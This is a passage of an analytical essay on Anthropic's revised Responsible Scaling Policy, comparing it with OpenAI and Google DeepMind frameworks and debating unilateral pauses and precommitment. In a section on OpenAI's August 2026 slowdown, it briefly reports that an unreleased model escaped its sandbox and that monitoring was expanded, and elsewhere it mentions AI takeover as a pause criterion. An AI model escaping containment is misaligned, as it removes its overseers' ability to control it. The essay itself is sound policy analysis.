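Appendix A of version 3.0 keeps a remnant of the old promise, in three scenarios that depend on what competitors are doing.

In the first case, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automated research), or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

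In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and again must delay until it can. In the third, a single competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make "a significant effort" to match it, but does not have to delay anything.

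If three other companies have highly capable models and only two of them are careful, neither duty to delay applies to Anthropic, because it is not in the lead and not all of its competitors are safe. At most, it would have to copy the better safeguards that were practical for it. The 2023 promise would have been hardest to keep in this situation, which is also where critics most wanted Anthropic to keep it.

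The first two scenarios also apply only to highly capable models. None of the scenarios would oblige Anthropic to delay a model that could help an expert team design a new pathogen but could not transform AI research. Anthropic may now release a potentially unsafe model even if no competitor has released one, unless it has clear evidence that none will soon develop one. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a stricter condition, that someone else released such a model first.

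Anthropic used to have to take precautions when it was in doubt about a model, but under Appendix A it has no duty to delay if it cannot establish what its competitors are doing. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

Karnofsky defends this by saying it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models, or even how capable their unreleased models are. If Anthropic promised to pause unless it had proof that others were careless, it might have to do something very costly that nobody thought was a good idea. He sees the appendix mainly as a signal of intentions and rates both its benefits and its drawbacks as "pretty low". But he thinks it could have a real effect if every leading company were as open about its safeguards as he expects Anthropic to be. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still had an appendix of competitor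 commitments.

### Going ahead on the strength of marginal risk

Version 3.0 also sets out what Anthropic must report if it continues despite high risk on the ground that competitors would impose much of that risk anyway. The requirements apply when Anthropic judges that systems like its own, taken across the industry, pose a high absolute risk, and it relies even partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. In its Risk Report, it must then compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

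Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This requirement is arguably the strongest new check in the policy, and the Trust had no such power under earlier versions. But the policy does not specify who decides whether a role is major. The board also still needs only to consult the Trust before amending the policy, so in principle it could remove the requirement without the Trust's consent.

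The new procedure requires Anthropic only to report whatever lobbying steps it took, whereas the old escape clause called for significant investment in lobbying.

### When outsiders must review the risks

Anthropic has to commission a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the omissions are that extensive. In February 2026 none of Anthropic's models counted as highly capable under this rule, though the company said it was already running pilots.

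Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work may not have family or romantic ties to its employees or share a home with them. Reviewers see almost everything and have about a month to publish their comments, which can include criticism of how Anthropic handled the review, but they cannot stop a release. Anthropic normally gives the report to the board and the Trust after the chief executive has approved it, and sends it to reviewers within a week of that. The review may therefore arrive after Anthropic has made its decision, although the company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report.

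Karnofsky concedes that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally be lower, and says it isn't partly because his team ran out of time. His more substantial reason is that a reviewer with access to secrets could make an unfair public accusation that Anthropic could not answer without revealing those secrets. He adds that suitable reviewers are scarce, because many Anthropic employees are friends with people at AI safety organisations and might become major donors to those organisations. He hopes that committing to review later will push Anthropic to gain experience with it now.

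### A year of preparation

Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025. Executives discussed the change for about a year, TIME reported, before Dario Amodei decided on it and the board approved it unanimously. According to Anthropic, the board then had six members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. Dario Amodei had made the decision as chief executive, and Daniela Amodei was married to Karnofsky, who led the change, so the unanimous vote was less of an independent check than it sounds.

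During that year Anthropic kept the old promise on its website while revising other parts of the policy. In May 2025 it wrote in version 2.2 that it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". By then Karnofsky, who saw no plausible way to have the most demanding safeguards ready in time, had spent three months arguing for a replacement. Anyone relying on the promise in 2025 had no way of knowing that the person working on it full time wanted to drop it, though companies often keep a policy in force while they debate its future.

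Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, writes in a comment on Karnofsky's post that he had repeatedly told Anthropic employees the company could not secure itself against state-backed hackers. He had expected Anthropic to change the standard before it had to meet it. Employees told him that the company was on track.

Karnofsky considered leaving the old policy in place until it was about to force a pause, or presenting the new one as what Anthropic would do if it used the escape clause. He rejected both, partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one built on achievable goals and one on whatever would make the risk very low. He also expected that if Anthropic used the escape clause, nobody would be alarmed and other developers would learn they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. He thought that moment could come fairly soon, and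 he wished the change had happened much faster.

### Why February 2026?

Anthropic's leaders and staff give overlapping explanations for the change but differ on the main reason. In the policy itself, Anthropic calls the problem one of collective action because the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and if one company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic lists ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that might be impossible for one company to provide. It says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. It chose instead to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

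Kaplan told TIME that the change was not a U-turn, and denied that Anthropic had given in to market pressure. He cited the absence of regulation and the immature science of testing models. Karnofsky gives design flaws as the main reason and sees nothing new in the lack of regulation. He acknowledges in a footnote that his account of what changed differs from the leadership's, and says he believes both are honest.

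Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, takes a view closer to Kaplan's. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he writes that the case for the old policy depended heavily on governments turning it into regulation. He now thinks this is extremely unlikely, which is why, in his account, version 3.0 relies on transparency instead. Karnofsky recalls that the first policy came out when hopes for strict regulation were near their peak, shortly before a British AI safety summit and an American executive order.

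These reasons explain why Anthropic wanted a different policy, but most of them had applied for a long time. The company had already complained in October 2024 that the science of testing was immature. The best-documented explanation for the timing is that a slow internal project, which Karnofsky had begun a year earlier, finished when Anthropic's leaders thought the company might cross the next thresholds within two years. Other people looked for a cause in the news of February 2026.

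On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, journalists were also reporting that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the company to lift its restrictions on military use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract and face what amounted to a government blacklist. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* said the two stories together painted a "chilling picture". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* acknowledged that Anthropic might always have planned the change for that week, but said it was hard not to see the company as starting to compromise on its principles.

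The only evidence for a link is the timing, and there is good evidence against one. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the two matters were unrelated. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, a CNN report by Duffy and Eadicicco, quotes a source familiar with the matter who said the same. These denials come from the company or people close to it, but later events support them.

The dispute was about whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had described it nine days earlier, after months of negotiations. Anthropic's limits on these uses did not depend on its promise to pause training, so dropping the promise gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety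 Guardrails* reported that the company then refused his demand before the deadline of 5:01 pm on 27 February. In March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reports that the company is challenging the designation in court. It would be odd for Anthropic to change its safety policy to appease the Pentagon and then refuse the Pentagon's actual demand two days later.

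The legal explanation is more plausible at first sight, because California's SB 53 gives large AI developers a reason to promise less. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that does not comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million and says the state's attorney general enforces the law.

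However, Anthropic had already separated the RSP from its legal compliance document. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the company published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53, while the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Changing the RSP in February therefore did not directly change the framework Anthropic had put forward for legal enforcement. The law clearly affected how Anthropic divided its documents, but we can only infer that it led the company to drop the pause, and the separation two months earlier counts against that inference.

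The law makes the additions in version 3.0 look somewhat less generous. Williams and Freund note that the information in the Risk Reports broadly matches what companies must give regulators under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, although the public might not see what regulators receive.

In its December post praising SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures that companies cannot quietly abandon their commitments "once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". The sentence is awkward because Anthropic's leaders had by then spent most of a year discussing how to drop a more demanding commitment, the pause, for reasons that included both more capable models and competition. However, the post was referring to transparency practices, which Anthropic has kept and extended, and Anthropic did not drop the pause quietly.

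Earlier in February 2026, Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $380 billion. A long pause would be extremely expensive for a company with that much money at stake. Anthropic's announcement contains no admission that the old policy could hinder its ability to compete in a growing market, although CNN reported that it did. The company also listed its rivals' adoption of similar frameworks among the old policy's successes, while CNN suggested that it had given up on a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety measures.

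Nothing that Anthropic or Karnofsky has published connects the change to the funding round, and Karnofsky had started a year before it. The general influence of commercial costs is much better documented. Karnofsky says he wanted the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". In a footnote to his post, he adds that if Anthropic gave business needs almost no weight compared with safety, it would not be competitive, and other developers would be unlikely to adopt its practices.

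Kaplan's denial is hard to test. He cited competition himself, saying that with competitors moving so fast, it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. A company that sincerely believed this would have dropped the promise, but so would one that wanted to protect its revenue.

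## The argument from competition: pausing alone would not make the world safer

Kaplan told TIME that competitors were "blazing ahead". He described a situation in which other developers carry on regardless and Anthropic might add no risk to the AI ecosystem as a whole by carrying on too. In that situation, a pause would hurt Anthropic badly without protecting anyone. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

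Anthropic makes the fuller case in one paragraph of version 3.0. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If Anthropic pauses, its competitors will go on training and releasing models.
2. The developers with the weakest protections will then set the pace.
3. Anthropic will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and its influence with it.
4. So a pause by Anthropic alone would not lower the total risk from AI, and might raise it.

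Anthropic claims only that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe". The argument depends on other companies going ahead without strong safeguards, and the appendix on competitors covers the case where they are careful. By Anthropic's own account, the situation the argument describes had not yet arisen, so the company dropped its promise because of a forecast of how others would behave.

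If no company can keep the world safe by itself, the rules have to bind every company. Anthropic therefore proposes that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Countries would try to agree on standards of evidence. Until then, auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work on a voluntary basis.

### Adding up the risks

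Anthropic should continue only if doing so is safer than pausing. That requires its research and influence to remove more risk than the company adds, both directly and by speeding up its competitors.

Take some made-up numbers, r = 1 and s = 2. If c = 0.5, continuing adds 1.5 units of risk and removes 2, so Anthropic should continue. If c = 1.5, continuing adds 2.5 and still removes 2, so Anthropic should pause. Anthropic's models and research are the same in both cases, and the answer changes only because its competitors react more strongly in the second.

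In Kaplan's scenario, r is about zero. How plausible this is depends on the kind of danger. If a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's unguarded model, Anthropic's model adds little danger. But the risk of an accident can grow with each additional developer. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of four developers has an independent 5 percent chance of disastrously losing control of an AI system. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 18.5 percent. A fifth developer with the same odds adds about four percentage points, raising the total to about 22.6 percent.

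Under version 3.0's definition of a marginal risk analysis, Anthropic may argue that its own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This assumes that Anthropic doesn't affect those other risks. But if its progress pushes other developers to move faster, some of their risk is avoidable, and Anthropic should count that part as its own.

Critics have made this point, and think that c in the example is large. In July 2025, seven months before version 3.0, Karnofsky recorded a long interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, published as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Its introduction mentions outside critics who worry that by staying at the frontier Anthropic encourages others to race, which could cancel out much or all of the good its research does.

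Other critics dispute r or s. A commenter on Karnofsky's post about the rewrite argued that a careful developer stops being careful if it moves as fast as it can to keep up with a careless one, so its r goes up. Another objected to s, doubting that Anthropic could persuade anyone to follow recommendations it does not follow itself, and compared this to preaching veganism while eating meat.

Karnofsky's case rests mostly on a high s. He told 80,000 Hours that a company with leading models can reduce risk in three ways that are much harder from outside:

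- It can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough that competitors adopt them. He compares this to early spending on solar power, which eventually produced something that could compete with coal.
- It can attract talented people by being responsible, which puts pressure on competitors to be responsible too.
- It can tell the world how powerful models behave and how people use them, whatever its competitors do.

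His examples include the classifiers described earlier and Clio, an Anthropic system for studying how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. He also mentions training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Other companies widely adopted these methods, but he admits that some people see them as commercial improvements that have done little for safety.

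The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether tougher competition might eventually force Anthropic to spend nearly everything on keeping up. Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility". If it happened, s would shrink while r and c stayed the same. He also said he did not know whether Anthropic would still be a leading developer in a few years.

The claims that s is high and that c is low are in tension. A high s requires Anthropic's competitors to respond to what it does, by copying its safety measures or competing for the people it attracts, while a low c requires them to be largely indifferent to how fast it moves. Karnofsky can partly answer this, since a company might copy a safeguard that is easy to adopt and still refuse to give up a chance of winning. But a company that watches Anthropic closely enough to copy its safeguards will presumably also notice when it releases a better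 model.

The comparison so far also assumes a lasting pause. Suppose instead that, with r = 1, c = 0.5 and s = 2, Anthropic could stop for a month to repair its safeguards, and that this lowered r to 0.2 but slightly reduced its influence, so that s fell to 1.9. Compared with stopping for good, going straight on lowers total risk by 0.5, while the short delay lowers it by 1.2. The argument from competition is therefore much stronger against the pause Karnofsky feared, which might have lasted years, than against a brief one.

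Anthropic would also be less likely to lose its research access during a short delay. A paused company could still study its existing models. It would fall behind only as others trained better ones, and how soon that happened would depend on its lead.

The claim about who sets the pace has a similar gap. The most capable developer sets the pace, and that is not necessarily the one with the weakest protections. If Anthropic were a few months ahead, its pause could slow the frontier for up to that long, until another developer caught up. If a careful company then took the lead, the careless ones would still not set the pace.

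### Would competitors rather slow down?

Anthropic and Karnofsky describe the competition in different ways. In the policy, Anthropic calls it a "collective action problem". Many people who worry about AI would go further and call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both hold back. If they are right, each AI company wants to slow down and speeds up only because it fears the others.

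Karnofsky emphatically rejects this model. He told 80,000 Hours that too many people in AI do not want to slow down at all. He said some do not believe in the risks, and he suspects that others would accept a chance of destroying the world for a chance at the most successful business ever. He expects such people would say "This is awesome!" if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and of recruiting ambitious staff.

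He cares whether the race is called a prisoner's dilemma partly for ethical reasons. He agrees that people should hold back when everyone would be better off if people like them did, as with littering, even if their own contribution is small. He also considers the view that people should choose as though they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. But he sees little or no correlation between his choice to leave the race and the choices of people who think nothing like him. He compares the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which nobody would call defecting.

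Karnofsky also considered what would happen if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous, and would like it to go much slower, stayed away from AI companies. He expects that progress would slow slightly, mainly because fewer people would be working on it, and that the remaining companies would take most of the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress, all else equal, but on balance he thinks the absence of these people would be bad.

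Wiblin suggested that the dilemma may have been real around 2019 to 2021, when only two or three companies led the field and their heads were more worried. Karnofsky agreed that a withdrawal would have slowed AI development more in the past. But he thought the effect would still have been moderate, and the extra time less useful, because people then would not have known what to do with it.

Wiblin also asked whether the heads of other companies might privately be more frightened than they admit. Karnofsky said he had a fair idea of what the big players tell different people, and that almost nothing would change if everyone said what they really thought. He said he would be most surprised to find Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or people working on AI in China secretly wishing for a slowdown. Outsiders cannot check his account, and he works for one of the competing companies.

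The policy does not flatly contradict Karnofsky's view, because Anthropic's point that one company cannot fix the problem by pausing could be true whether or not the others want to slow down. But the two views call for different remedies. If the companies would all rather slow down, they can help each other by making conditional promises and finding ways to check them. If they want to race, probably only compulsion or safety measures that burden them very little will work. This helps explain why Karnofsky expected little from Anthropic's appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

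Some of the evidence counts against him. If the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say they cannot slow down without regulators, at least two leading companies seem to be in something like a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI later made a similar argument. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. They propose that all developers show their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed limits.

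Public statements of this kind are easy to make, and companies may make them partly to look responsible. Even if the statements are sincere, they cover only some of the companies. Karnofsky conceded that if all the leading companies had responsible scaling policies, and each went ahead only because the others might, the problem "should be solvable". But he thinks "a couple actual defectors" change what the rest should do. His disagreement with people who see a prisoner's dilemma is therefore largely about how many companies would refuse to slow down, and how close behind those companies are.

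### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

The first step of the argument, that competitors would continue, is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's written policy at the time, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers three kinds of ability, with a High and a Critical threshold for each: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve AI. A model past the High threshold must have adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development and says it will "halt further development" until it has specified what they should be.

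A model could reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It could also reach the threshold in AI research by letting OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

As written, this was a unilateral commitment much like the one Anthropic later dropped, and it had similar weaknesses. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, so it might never have to apply the wording about halting. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can reject them.

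OpenAI also allows itself to lower its own requirements for a kind of ability if another developer releases a dangerous system with that ability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

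OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), shortened this to a statement that the company "may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. The framework's conditions make the clause stricter than it sounds. They are also stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which did not require Anthropic to stay ahead of the careless competitor on safety.

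In February 2025, Google DeepMind was already close to Anthropic's later position. When it announced the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described its recommended security levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply to models with a given dangerous ability. It recommended especially high levels for AI that can do AI research. The third version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published that September, was more explicit, calling the safety of frontier models a global public good and stating that protective measures work best when the whole industry adopts them.

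A direct competitor had therefore already separated its own plans from its recommendations to everyone, as Anthropic did. The reasoning is easiest to accept for security, because strong security at one company protects the world much less if thieves can steal an equally capable model from a less careful company. It is harder to accept for a model that might pursue dangerous goals of its own, because the developer can reduce that risk directly by not building the model.

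In August 2026 OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, did slow down. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the slowdown to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

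For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

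OpenAI's slowdown is evidence against the claim that competitors will always continue. It also shows that a company can pause without giving up safety research, since OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first. But it does not show that OpenAI would have matched a pause by Anthropic. OpenAI was responding to dangers in its own systems, continued some training of Astra under stricter controls, and did not describe the slowdown as an attempt to get others to stop.

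The episode fits less well with Karnofsky's statement in February that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Six months later OpenAI slowed down, citing the possible crossing of a threshold in its own policy as one reason. Karnofsky could reply that two weeks is not a significant slowdown, or that the incident influenced OpenAI's decision more than the framework did. But the larger run was still on hold when OpenAI wrote about it, and Anthropic itself announced a delay in November.

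### If every developer reasoned this way

Any of Anthropic's competitors could make the argument from competition equally well. If five companies each had a model that could cause a disaster, each could truthfully say that the danger would remain if it stopped alone. If all five acted on this reasoning, none would stop, even though stopping together would remove the danger.

Policies that adjust to competitors can also lower standards step by step. Under OpenAI's clause, a company may weaken its safeguards if they remain better than a careless developer's. If every careful company had such a clause, each could end up with safeguards only slightly better than the worst developer's. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, is meant to prevent this. But each company might judge that its own small reduction doesn't meaningfully increase risk, and the reductions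 could still add up.

Karnofsky accepts the basic point. He suggested to 80,000 Hours that a company in this position should say openly that it would not go ahead if the others stopped, which might change what the others do. In his post on version 3.0, he added that he would not want Anthropic to proceed with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause, voluntary or not, seemed a real alternative. But he does not want it to promise a pause that would apply even without that alternative.

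That answer depends on the company correctly judging whether a joint pause is possible. A company that expects to be left behind will tend to conclude that it isn't possible, and may not try hard to find out. Version 3.0 does not require Anthropic to offer its competitors a joint pause before going ahead.

Having a safety policy also doesn't show that a company would join a pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Karnofsky doubts that the heads of two of them, Meta and Musk's xAI, would want to slow down. None of the twelve is Chinese, so even a pause by all of them would leave out some serious competitors.

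### Does dropping the pledge start a race to the bottom?

Critics also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's policy may feel free to give up the aim of keeping their own risks low whatever their competitors do, now that Anthropic has openly done so. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that it was valuable to have even one company committed to showing that its systems were safe. If no company did this, releasing models without such proof could come to look like standard practice.

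There is good evidence that competitors read Anthropic's policy. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its reports on models' abilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated RSP. This supports Anthropic's claim to have influence, but that influence could also spread a weaker policy.

Karnofsky replies that promises to pause alone were not doing much good, so losing them does little harm. He argues that they distort planning and risk assessment at a company that cares about safety, and that a company that made the promise to look good would drop it as soon as it had to pause. He also thinks the public would find the promise unreasonable once people understood what it required, and that this would discredit safety policies in general.

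Karnofsky gives a similar reply about regulators. They might conclude from version 3.0 that companies' safety recommendations are just talk, because the companies do not plan to follow them unilaterally. Or they might conclude that AI safety cannot be left to companies and needs stronger laws. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true, and that Anthropic should not keep a burdensome policy to hide them.

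This argument appears honest, but it assumes that Anthropic would have broken the promise anyway. If Anthropic might have kept it, regulators lost a working example of a company accepting a real limit, the kind of example Karnofsky had wanted these policies to provide.

So far, neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI has obviously followed Anthropic in weakening its safety commitments. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026, less than two months after Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, judged it an improvement overall, partly because of a stricter security standard, but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August. Neither case shows much about what would have happened without Anthropic's change, and OpenAI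 had an incident to respond to. But both are evidence against a quick, general loosening of safety commitments.

### Could a pause work as an alarm?

A pause might also reduce risk by persuading people. If a successful company gave up revenue because it thought its next model was dangerous, governments would have more reason to believe the company than if it only published a warning. Through s, the earlier example assumes that only continuing brings influence, but pausing would then bring some of it too.

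Karnofsky agrees that this could happen and says a lone pause may turn out to be a good idea. But he expected that in the political climate of early 2026 a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist", energise competitors, and help them recruit and raise money. He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, since a company that has stopped and is falling behind appears to want everyone else to stop because it cannot win.

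This last point is plausible, but it conflicts with another reason people might trust a warning. A leading company that keeps racing while calling for a slowdown may seem insincere. A company that stops while ahead avoids both problems for as long as its lead lasts, so the best time to warn people may be early in a pause. Karnofsky worries that the evidence would still be too weak then to convince anyone.

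He told 80,000 Hours what would make him stop if he were running an AI company, stressing that he was not speaking for Anthropic or trying to match its policy. He would stop, whatever competitors did, if a system could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If a system might be able to take over the world and might want to, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish. He would ask his policy team, and people with contacts at other companies, whether an announcement would lead to serious regulation or just to mockery.

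He has also written a private document on when a company should pause alone, which he said he might adapt for publication. Outsiders cannot compare Anthropic's conduct to his criteria until he publishes them, and even then the criteria would be his own, not the company's.

Some critics think Karnofsky too readily treats public opinion as something companies have to accept. One commenter wanted Dario Amodei to say loudly that a worldwide pause is possible and desirable, arguing that frontier companies help create the political will they say is missing. Karnofsky had told 80,000 Hours that he constantly calls the situation terrifying and says the world would probably pause if everyone thought as he did, but that this had little effect as far as he could see. An adviser's interviews are a much weaker test of whether speaking out works than a leading company saying the same thing officially,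 or stopping work to show that it means it.

OpenAI's slowdown followed a specific incident that people could understand. Karnofsky was talking about a pause based on ambiguous test results, before anything had gone wrong, so OpenAI's example does not settle the question either.

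## The argument against binding the company in advance

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic may one day be right to pause alone, but he objects to promising it in advance. His argument is about whether anyone can say years ahead when a lone pause would help, whereas the argument from competition is about whether it would help at all.

### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him however much he begs. When he does beg, they keep rowing until the ship is past the Sirens.

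The social theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain precommitment, which means deliberately restricting one's own future choices. More options are usually better than fewer, but Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) deals with the exceptions. People may want to protect themselves against passion, a change in their preferences, or time-inconsistency, where the plan that looks best now will no longer look best when it is time to act. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists.

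A government can have the last of these problems even if it stays calm. The Nobel Prize committee (2004) honoured the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott partly for showing this in a 1977 paper on rules and discretion. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is the better choice, and people who foresee this will build. The government makes a sensible decision at every step but still ends up with houses it didn't want, and it would have done better with a rule it could not break.

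Binding oneself works well when the earlier self is the better judge. Ulysses knew what the Sirens would do to him and roughly how long he would need to stay tied up. But if the ship had caught fire while he was bound, his crew would have ignored his sensible orders along with his mad ones. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

It isn't obvious whether Anthropic's judgement in 2023 or in 2026 deserves more trust. By 2026 the company knew far more about dangerous capabilities, security and the politics of regulation, which Karnofsky emphasises. But it was also worth about $380 billion and much closer to the thresholds that would have required it to stop. His critics emphasise that it now had more to lose, which is a reason to trust its earlier judgement.

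### Who mentioned the mast?

Semafor reported that Anthropic had chosen a more flexible system over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a phrase it said an unnamed board member had written. No statement by any of Anthropic's six directors containing the phrase has surfaced.

Karnofsky, who was not on the board, used nearly the same words on the day Anthropic published version 3.0. His post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, has both "binding ourselves to the mast" and "binding oneself to the mast". Semafor may have been quoting this post and misdescribed its author. An editor changing "oneself" to "ourselves" would explain the square brackets, but not the different verb. Alternatively, a director may have written something similar elsewhere. So far only Semafor makes the attribution, and it is not good evidence of what the board thought.

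Karnofsky was describing a view of the old policy that he rejects. He says he always thought of the RSP as a first version that Anthropic would improve. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

### Why Karnofsky distrusts rigid promises

Karnofsky calls a rigid commitment a double-edged sword. It makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company anticipated the future well enough, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't. The less sure a company is that it can write a good promise, the more it should worry about making one. AI changes fast, and Karnofsky now thinks good promises are harder to write than he used to believe.

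He expects a bad promise to do harm in several ways. It takes up the time of the employees who care most about safety, because they usually do the work it creates. People who find a requirement unreasonable may try to follow its wording and forget its purpose. And if a requirement hurts the business a lot for a small gain in safety, it can turn people against safety policies in general.

Anthropic's history offers some support for the first two. The focus on stolen model weights may have displaced more ordinary security work, and the late narrowing of the ASL-3 standard could be an example of keeping to the letter of a rule, though Karnofsky doesn't present it as one. He gives no comparable example of a backlash, so that part is more of a prediction.

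He also complicates his case by admitting that, when he first promoted these policies, he already believed protecting model weights from state hackers would be impossible if very powerful AI arrived soon. He still thought it was worth agreeing that such protection was desirable and starting to work towards it. He assumed that companies would object to requirements they could not meet, and that people would eventually "figure something out" if AI moved quickly and no regulation came. He did not expect the requirements to become promises that were very difficult to change.

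The speed of AI progress explains only part of what went wrong. One of the people behind the idea doubted from the start that developers could meet one of its central requirements in time and relied on later revision to deal with this, but readers of Anthropic's policy in 2023 could not have known that.

He says he would have argued for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had known how people would react to later changes. If people treat any loosening as dishonourable, companies will make smaller promises and be slower to admit mistakes. He wants good policies to be hard to change for bad reasons, and asks people to judge each change on its merits.

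That is a reasonable request to make of colleagues, who can see most of the evidence, but outsiders often don't know how close a company is to a threshold, how hard it tried to meet a standard, or what its executives said about revenue. Being suspicious whenever a company loosens a promise is a crude test, but outsiders without this information have few better ones.

Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to pausing. He says that whether Anthropic should pause alone would depend on the political environment, the evidence it could provide, and who would find that evidence convincing. He has "very low confidence" that he could turn these into conditions precise enough for a policy. He particularly opposes a promise to stop when the company first believes its systems are dangerous, because he expects that to happen well before it can persuade anyone else.

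In version 3.1, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. The company says this was already true under version 3.0. Karnofsky wants this kind of flexibility, but outsiders cannot tell from the statement when Anthropic would use it.

His argument is strong against promises whose value depends on politics several years away, but much weaker against those that require little foresight, such as the ones Williams and Freund suggest. Williams and Freund, who on balance support the rewrite, say Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or to getting the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

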